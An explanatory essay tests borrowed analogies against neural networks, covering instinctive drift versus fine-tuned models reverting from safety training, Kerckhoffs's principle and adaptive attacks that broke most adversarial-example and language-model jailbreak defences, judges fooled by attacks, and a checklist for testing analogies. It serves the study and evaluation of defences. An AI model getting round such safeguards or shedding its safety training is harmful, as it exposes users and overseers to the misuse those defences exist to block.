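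In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction apparently brought out a way of working that random rewards could sometimes strengthen, much as the approach of food brought out pecking in the pigeons.

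The model could learn from true rewards before it gained much from random ones. A version from early in pretraining gained less than 1 point on average from either kind. By the end of pretraining, true rewards raised scores by an average of 79.5 points, and random ones by 4.3. Soon after the change of training text, random rewards raised scores by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain. Across 12 later versions, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

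Mao and colleagues concede that the model may have learned only to produce its answers more reliably, without understanding anything new. That would still fit the broader pattern, since random rewards can bring out an ability that a model uses inconsistently, but there is no sign that they can teach it a new one.

### The raccoon that would not let go

The Brelands' raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go of it. He rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held on to it for several seconds. With two coins, he spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior got worse over time, although it earned him nothing. The Brelands had to abandon their planned display with a raccoon and a piggy bank.

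Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank for food, and did it quickly at first. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins roughly 6 feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. At least a fifth of them began to grab the capsules instead, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. The birds had pecked properly at stationary capsules, and the grabbing almost always started only after the capsules had begun to roll down the slide.

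Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Raccoons instinctively rub and dip food such as crayfish, pigs root for theirs, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. The animals drifted into these behaviors even though doing so took more work and delayed food that the trained act would have brought at once. The Brelands had by then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and nothing in the theory of conditioning had led them to expect these failures.

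### Do language models return to their pretraining?

A language model learns many behaviours in pretraining, before any developer rewards it, so an animal trainer might expect fine-tuning to wear off as an animal's training can. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further. They call this elasticity.

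In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. Going back was easier, with a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. In one comparison, for Llama 2 13B and a set of safe answers, the loss was 0.2320 going back and 0.2327 going forward.

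Another experiment more closely resembled retraining an animal. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 opposite examples. Models given more examples in the first round started out better, but they deteriorated faster in the second and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

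Ji and colleagues compare the process to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data and predicts that a disturbance changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would change roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The theory assumes a particular distribution of the data, which the researchers say needs testing. It also describes a model trained on all the data together, not one that is pretrained first and fine-tuned later.

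The comparison with the raccoon fails in an important way, because the Brelands' animals drifted away from the trained act while they were still being fed for it, whereas Ji and colleagues stopped training the desired behaviour and trained its opposite. Unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, so the experiment cannot fully separate reversion from ordinary learning. Ji and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. That data did not train the opposite behaviour, but the safety training had still ended.

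A fair test of drift would keep rewarding the trained behaviour and check whether the model moved back towards its pretrained behaviour even though this lowered its reward. Developers would also have to leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, because that penalty would partly cause any return.

We have good reason to expect language models to behave differently from the animals. Food rewarded the pig for carrying coins, but the expectation of food also seems to have brought out rooting, and hunger strengthened the rooting. A language model has no hunger, and a reward in training is only a number that determines how its weights change. Its pretrained habits also did not evolve to help it obtain that reward. Unless something in training favours a return to those habits, nothing obvious would strengthen them.

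The Brelands' explanation of their mistake applies to language models better than the drift itself does. They blamed conditioning theory for assuming that an animal starts as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that trainers can attach any response to any stimulus about equally easily. The experiments with random rewards count against the first two assumptions for language models too, because the same training helped some models and did nothing for others. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing training methods on several families of models.

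Breland and Breland began their paper by suggesting that studying the white rat might not reveal everything about behaviour. A similar concern may apply to the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, because 44 of the 46 that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

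## Should a defence be judged against an attacker who knows how it works?

Testing a defence on a single collection of attacks can mislead, just as testing a training method on a single family of models can. Cipher designers have dealt with this problem since the nineteenth century by assuming that the enemy knows how the cipher works and asking whether it would still protect the message.

A defence should be judged against an attacker who knows how it works, at least when one successful attack could do serious harm. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies tested 32 defences of image classifiers this way, and only two proved as robust as claimed. The rule is harder to apply to language models, because people disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

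### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents can change it whenever they like.

Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army's code books and devices pass through many hands, so the enemy could capture them in any battle. He wanted the French army to use only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

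In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He conceded that codebreakers often don't, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out. He added that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. If the enemy also has to work out which of three equally likely types of cipher the sender used, that adds only 1.6 bits.

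### A list of attacks and the worst allowed input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. To compare defences, researchers limit how large the change may be. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Each picture has 3,072 colour values with up to 17 allowed settings each, so the number of allowed versions can be nearly 3,800 digits long, and a list of past attacks covers almost none of them.

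Let ℓ be 1 if the defence fails on an input and 0 if it holds. A static test takes the average over a fixed list of altered pictures, a₁ to a<sub>n</sub>. A worst-case test takes the maximum over B(x<sub>i</sub>), the set of all allowed versions of each picture x<sub>i</sub>:

$$\text{static failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(a_i), \qquad \text{worst-case failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ell(x')$$

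Suppose 100 pictures have 1,000 allowed versions each, and the defence fails on exactly one version of each picture. The static test uses one version of each picture, and the defence happens to fail on only one of them, so it scores 99%. An attacker who can choose any allowed version will always pick the one that defeats the defence, so the worst-case score is 0%.

Researchers can't test a defence against every possible attack, so they approximate the worst case with an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

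A defence's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers combine attacks. If three attacks each fool a classifier on a different third of the pictures, its accuracy against any one of them is 67%. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each picture, which gives an accuracy of 0%.

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both miss, so the errors are no longer independent. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of defences and found that they were not significantly more resilient than the individual defences. A fixed list of attacks has the weakness described by the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because an opponent can exploit whatever the list leaves out.

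### The record in image classification

Three studies tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods of detecting altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen defences from three such conferences and estimated how many developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

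| Year of study | Defences tested | Kept their claims | Share of developers who had tried adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 0 | Close to zero |
| 2018 | 9 | 2 | One third |
| 2020 | 13 | 0 | Nearly all |

One detector in the 2017 study had results close to the 99% and 0% in the invented example. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered pictures that Carlini and Wagner made without taking it into account. When they made pictures designed to evade it, it caught none, and the alterations had to be only about 10% larger.

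The last column of the table shows that the security rule changed what developers did, but that trying an adaptive attack was not enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own, and that better attacks needed no new techniques. They conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs its own analysis.

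Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent. But others can easily verify a successful attack, and Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or altered pictures to the developers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked. The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but the wider record looks similar. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks have succeeded.

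### What the surviving defences had in common

The two defences that kept their claims in 2018 both trained the network on altered pictures. The better-known one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, builds the worst case into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x'\in B(x_i)} L(x', y_i;\theta)$$

For each picture, the computer searches for the allowed version with the highest loss L. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on that version, using the correct label y<sub>i</sub>. Ordinary training uses only the original picture.

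A defence can perform about as well as its developers claimed and still be insecure. Madry's network got 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under the best attack that Athalye and colleagues found, while an ordinary network gets 95% of unaltered pictures right. The other defence whose claim held up got only 15% right, with changes half as large, but its developers had claimed only about 16%.

Adding to this kind of training could even weaken the defence. One group combined it with a new way of encoding colours and reported 80% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. The group had trained its network using a weaker search for the worst case, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

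Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 steps, using larger networks and much more training data. They measured this with a standard set of automated attacks, so an attack designed for their network might lower that figure. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes small changes to pictures as a largely unsolved problem.

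A mathematical guarantee avoids the need to search for attacks. Suppose a classifier's score for the right answer is 3 points ahead of the next, and someone has proved that each unit of distance the input moves can reduce this lead by at most 2 points. The answer then can't change within a distance of 3/2 = 1.5. This guarantee is called certified robustness, and it covers every input within that distance, including ones no attacker has thought of.

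The guaranteed radius is usually small. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding random noise to many copies of each picture and taking the most common answer. For 49% of pictures, they could guarantee the right answer after any change within a distance of 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as a slight rotation of the whole picture.

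### Do real attackers know that much?

It makes sense to test a defence against a fully informed attacker, even though most real attackers have limited knowledge, time and money. Even if a weakness in a widely used network was hard to find, anyone who learns of it can easily exploit it. Kerckhoffs made a similar argument about ciphers. Some people argued that a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, because a battlefield message needs to stay secret only that long. He replied that some messages, such as those from a besieged town, matter for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can read every other message that uses it.

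Knowing less does not seem to hinder attackers much. Carlini and Wagner also broke detectors when they knew the training method but had no access to the trained detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against attackers who could not see inside the network, and seven of the defences were only marginally better than no defence.

Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But computing time does matter in cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key, and each extra bit in the key doubles that work. A tenfold increase is trivial by comparison, and nobody has found a way to make networks harder to attack with as little effort as adding bits to a key.

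A worst-case test can also reject a defence that helps in practice. Suppose 10,000 people without any special knowledge try to misuse a system. A filter that stops 99% of them lets 100 through, while a useless filter lets all 10,000 through. An informed attacker might get past both every time, and both would then score 0% on a worst-case test. If each success does limited harm, the first filter is still worth having.

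Rando and colleagues agree that layers of imperfect protection have benefited users, and that newer models may be harder to attack on average. But they say that the worst case has barely improved, and that rare successful attacks become more serious as models become more capable. Developers could reasonably report both average and worst-case scores, as long as they state which attacker they assumed for each. The average is more useful for a spam filter, while the worst case is more useful for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

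### When has an attack on a language model succeeded?

In 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences of language models got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded in the originally reported tests. Defences of image models have a similar record, but an attack's success is harder to measure for language models.

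For a picture, the allowed changes have a limit and the correct label is known. A language model can receive any text, and researchers have to decide whether its answer is harmful. They often leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues describe several ways in which such a judge can distort the results:

- It may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.
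- An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so a real success counts as a failure.
- A developer could use the same judge inside the defence to block answers. The defence would then get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

Usefulness is also hard to measure, because no single test covers everything people use a language model for. A defence still has to preserve it, since a model that refuses every request is safe but worthless.

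These difficulties also affect how developers build defences. Madry's method needs a program that can find very bad inputs during training. For language models, people are still better than programs at finding these inputs, so developers mostly train on attacks that are already known. Like any defence based on a fixed list, this can fail against attacks that aren't on the list.

The problem is less severe when the harm is a specific action. If a defence is meant to stop an AI agent from sending emails without permission, researchers can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on such narrow, well-defined problems, although some researchers reply that broader problems are closer to real security.

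### A network has no key to change

The analogy with security works well for evaluation. With networks as with ciphers, an attacker who knows how the defence works can look for the inputs or messages it handles worst. The principle could still have proved wrong for networks, since defences that passed static tests might have withstood adaptive attacks too.

The comparison with cryptography works less well for repairs, because there is little evidence that each flaw in a network has a lasting fix. When an enemy learns the key to a sound cipher, the correspondents choose a new key and are safe again. A network has no equivalent to changing the key. Its developers could train a new network with different weights, but Carlini and Wagner note that an altered picture that fools one network often fools another, even if the two were trained on different data.

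## What separates durable analogies from misleading ones?

Cryptographers were right that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, but their usual repair, changing the key, has no counterpart in a neural network. Since both the reliable expectation and the misleading one came from the same field, nobody could have used the field's reputation to decide which to trust.

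The best sign that an analogy will last is that people can check the premises behind the source field's reasoning in a neural network. Checking them would have cast doubt on four expectations that failed, though in one case only if someone had noticed the premise that mattered. Knowing that an expectation comes from a mathematical field, or that it is falsifiable, helps much less. The known successes are too selective a sample to show how often borrowed ideas prove right.

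### Four accounts of a good analogy

Philosophers call the familiar subject of an analogy the source and the new one the target. Counting the similarities between them isn't enough to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example: "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

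Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several better tests. These tests give different results for the expectation that developers can patch a network's flaws one by one, as programmers fix bugs.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy into three groups, using terms from Keynes. The positive analogy consists of known similarities. For example, programs and neural networks both run on computers, and both fail on particular inputs. The negative analogy consists of known differences. People write programs line by line, whereas training sets a network's weights. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Whether a repaired network would stay repaired was part of the neutral analogy when research on adversarial examples began, because nobody knew the answer.

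Hesse required that, in the source, the known similarities be causally connected to the feature being carried over. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential part of the source. The patching analogy would have passed this test at first, because faulty lines cause software failures and no experiment had yet shown that networks lacked an equivalent. Her test can also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal might attract lightning too. His analogy would have failed her test, because he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction.

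The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy carries over relations between things and leaves out most of their individual attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. People also prefer to carry over relations that form a connected system. They apply "more massive than" to the atom because mass, force and motion constrain one another, but not "hotter than", which plays no part in that system.

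An analogy can have a clear structure and still mislead. In the patching analogy, a bug causes a failure, and removing the bug prevents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with the argument that simple life could exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life despite being less similar to Antarctica.

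Paul Bartha, another philosopher, starts from why the source behaves as it does. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), he restates his two requirements for an analogy. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the expected one, and the target must not lack anything essential to that connection. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but sceptical critic.

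Patching works in software because programmers keep the parts of a program separate, so a change to one part usually leaves the others alone. Whether the analogy extends to neural networks depends on whether they also have separate parts. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues showed that concepts sharing the same weights interfere with one another during learning. Their result gave reason to doubt the patching analogy long before anyone tested a defence.

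John Norton denies that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each inference depends on a particular fact about the source and the target, which people have to investigate. Engineers, for example, compare the way a fluid in a pipe loses momentum through friction with the way it loses heat. If the two processes work alike, two measured quantities should obey a simple equation:

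$$\frac{f}{8} = St$$

The Reynolds analogy relates the friction factor, which describes the loss of momentum, to the Stanton number, which describes the transfer of heat. Measurements showed that this relation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. An analogy can also hold for one purpose and fail for another. Comparing the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid gave poor predictions of its energy levels but good predictions of when it would split.

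The analogy to software patching depends on whether a repair still works against an attacker who knows about it. Researchers tested 32 published defences of image classifiers this way, and 30 were weaker than claimed.

Bartha objects that the fact Norton asks for is often what the analogy was supposed to help people discover. Norton's test gives the right answer about patching, but only after the experiments have been done. Bartha's requirements are more useful for deciding whether an idea is worth an experiment.

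### Testing four marks on four failures

These accounts, together with the successful cases, suggest four marks of a durable expectation:

- Checkable premises: people can test in a network the conditions that the source field's reasoning depends on.
- Impersonal reason: the reasoning rests on optimisation, statistics or information, and not on the nature of organisms or institutions.
- Risk: the expectation makes a prediction that could fail.
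- Warning: the expectation tells people not to trust a measure, and doesn't declare something impossible.

The table shows how each mark does on four expectations that failed or misled. "Right" means someone relying on the mark beforehand would have distrusted the expectation, and "wrong" means they would have trusted it.

| Expectation | Checkable premises | Impersonal reason | Risk | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
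| Larger models must overfit | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Developers can patch flaws one by one | Right | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
| Nothing can learn grammar from text without innate structure | Right | Unclear | Wrong | Right |
| A model has one consistent set of beliefs | Right | Right | Wrong | No verdict |

The expectation that larger models must overfit had two of the marks of a durable analogy, since it came from statistics and made a risky prediction. Its weakness was the unstated premise that a model able to fit noise will do badly on new data whichever fit it ends up with. Training appears to favour some perfect fits over others, as the statistical review *Deep learning* (2021) notes.

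Someone could have checked that premise on a small problem. Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten data points using a simple network with random, fixed first-layer weights. The overall size of the remaining weights, on their scale, fell from about 695 with 40 units to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother. The larger model had more ways to fit the points, including some simpler ones.

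Statistics also contained better theories of the same problem. Wilson points to a bound that assigns each possible trained model h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with weights that add up to no more than 1. For n independent examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

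The bound depends on how much weight the trained model was given in advance, not on its number of parameters. A common choice gives more weight to models that compress to smaller files. Suppose a network has a weight of 2<sup>−20,000</sup>, roughly what it would get if it compressed to 20,000 bits. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, its expected error rate is at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error rate, even if it has a billion parameters.

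Wilson traces bounds of this kind to work from 1984 and 1999. He contrasts them with VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two other statistical measures, which penalise a model for being able to fit noise and do not explain why large networks do well. All of these theories come from statistics, so their field of origin can't distinguish the durable ones from the misleading ones.

The textbook advice also included a warning not to trust training error, which is still sound. Only the prohibition on fitting the training data perfectly failed.

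How badly the older theory of overfitting failed depends on the data and the model. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that error most often fell steadily as models grew, and that adding wrong labels to the training set produced a peak. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet perfectly, more than many ImageNet networks had, and they considered the older theory more appropriate for networks too small to fit their data. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) says that nobody can yet predict in general when fitting noise does harm. In practice, it often does only a little.

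The patching expectation rests on how programmers organise code rather than on optimisation or statistics, so a strict reader would also have distrusted it for that reason. The last mark doesn't help here, because the expectation is a reassurance rather than a warning or a prohibition.

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn a grammar without innate knowledge of its structure, and some people expected the same of machines. A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 seemed to support them. It showed that a learner who sees only correct sentences cannot be sure of identifying the right language, even among some fairly simple classes of languages. But Gold required the learner to find exactly the right language, whatever order the sentences came in, while a language model only has to give good probabilities to typical text. In 1969 James Horning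 showed that an important class of grammars can be learned from correct sentences alone if the sentences are a random sample and the learner may use probabilities. Someone who compared Gold's premises with the way people train language models would have had reason to doubt that his theorem ruled out learning grammar from text.

Language models now write grammatical text, which settles the claim about machines but not the one about children, because most of these models were trained on far more words than any child hears. Their architecture also biases what they learn, though nobody designed it around a theory of grammar.

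The idea that a model draws every answer from one consistent set of beliefs comes from the way people describe one another. It is hard to reconcile with models that learned "A is B" but often could not name A when given B. The idea may still come to mind easily, because chatbots write much as people do and surface resemblance helps people recall a comparison. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue about a situation with the same underlying structure as a film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't.

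Judging an analogy by whether it made risky predictions gave the wrong answer all four times, because a risky prediction can be false. Such a prediction becomes useful later, when it lets people discover the mistake.

A useful mark must also accept the expectations that held up. The warning mark would exclude several of them:

- that predicting text amounts to compressing it;
- that a word's contexts carry information about its meaning;
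- that networks spread concepts over many units;
- that loss follows a power law.

The statistician's caution about probes and the cryptographer's rule about informed attackers would both pass this test. The test is therefore a reason to distrust prohibitions, but not a requirement for every borrowed idea.

The test for an impersonal reason should also be applied to the reason itself rather than to the source field. Applied to the field, it would rule out Clever Hans, Campbell's law and the animal trainers' method of shaping, which concern a horse, institutions and performing animals. All three held up in networks, at least in part, because rewarding a result strengthens whatever produces it, whether or not the learner is alive. Instinctive drift does seem to depend on a living learner, and nobody has clearly shown it in language models.

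### How far does hindsight flatter the list?

A sceptic can object that the successes look impressive only because people chose them after seeing the results. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) cites the comparison of light with water waves as an analogy that helps people reason. But the same comparison led nineteenth-century physicists to expect that light, like water waves, needs a medium, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned that idea after Einstein's theory of relativity. Norton points out that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped the earlier physicists, because the analogy looked strong until later discoveries.

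The marks have the same weakness. If a useless mark had an even chance of giving the right answer about any one expectation, it would be right about all four failures one time in 16. Someone who tried 20 such marks, each independent of the others, would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Checkable premises have a perfect record in the table, but the crucial premise was much easier to identify once the experiments had shown where to look.

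Nobody has counted the expectations that people brought to deep learning from other fields and later dropped. If there had been 200 expectations, and one in 20 matched the behaviour of networks by luck, there would be ten apparent successes.

A person who warns that a measure may mislead also loses nothing while the measure works, and will be right sooner or later. People remember the warning that preceded a failure and forget the ones that led to unnecessary checks.

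A false expectation can keep people from seeing the evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some misleading analogies become entrenched because people gather data that conform to them. Something similar may have happened with overfitting. According to Belkin and colleagues, statisticians usually studied linear models with a small, fixed set of features or used methods that smooth the fit. Either practice can conceal the second fall in error. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), by Loog and colleagues, cites pattern recognition papers from 1998 and 2000 as well as the earlier work in physics.

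Finally, some of the fields on the list helped to build neural networks, so counting each one as a separate witness exaggerates the evidence.

The objection is weakest against theorems, such as the one linking prediction to compression, because a proof holds no matter how many other borrowed ideas failed.

Specific forecasts also hold up fairly well, such as McCoy and colleagues' prediction of which sentences would fool a network, or Gao and colleagues' formula for picking the best of many answers. These are probably not just the lucky few among many failed forecasts, because luck would rarely make networks score far below chance on exactly the predicted sentences, or keep a formula accurate so far beyond the data it was fitted to.

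A warning deserves credit if it tells people which test to run and that test often finds a problem. Tests based on the cryptographer's rule found problems in 30 of the 32 defences. Such counts are rare, though this one covers defences rather than borrowed ideas. A general reminder that measures can mislead deserves much less credit because it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

Shared ancestry matters less for economics, animal training and nineteenth-century cryptography than for information theory or connectionist psychology.

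Nobody knows what proportion of expectations borrowed from other fields come true, so the successes can't be used to estimate a new one's chances. This is also a serious objection to analogies based on matching regularities, such as the power laws of physics, where the cause is still unknown. It doesn't undermine an analogy when people have checked why the expectation came true as well as whether it did.

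### How to test an expectation before relying on it

A psychologist who knows that people remember material better when they spread practice over several sessions might expect the same of a language model.

1. Write down why the expectation holds in the source field. One explanation is that memories partly fade between sessions, and that the effort of recalling them makes them stronger.
2. Look for each premise in the network. A model's weights do not change while training is paused, so waiting achieves nothing. Training on other text in between does change them, and it may partly overwrite what the model learned.
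3. Ask someone who knows neural networks to argue against the analogy. They might object that a model doesn't try to recall an example before training on it again, so the effort of recall may have no counterpart.
4. Before running anything, write down what result would count against the expectation. Here, it would fail if a model remembered examples no better when other text came between the repetitions than when the repetitions came one after another.
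5. Run the test on a small model and include a control. Both versions should see each example equally often, and both should train on the same amount of other text after the last repetition. Otherwise the model with spread-out practice may do better only because it saw the examples more recently.
6. Repeat the test on another family of models and at a larger size, and rely on the expectation only within the range tested.
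7. Publish the result even if the expectation fails, so that other people can count the failures too.
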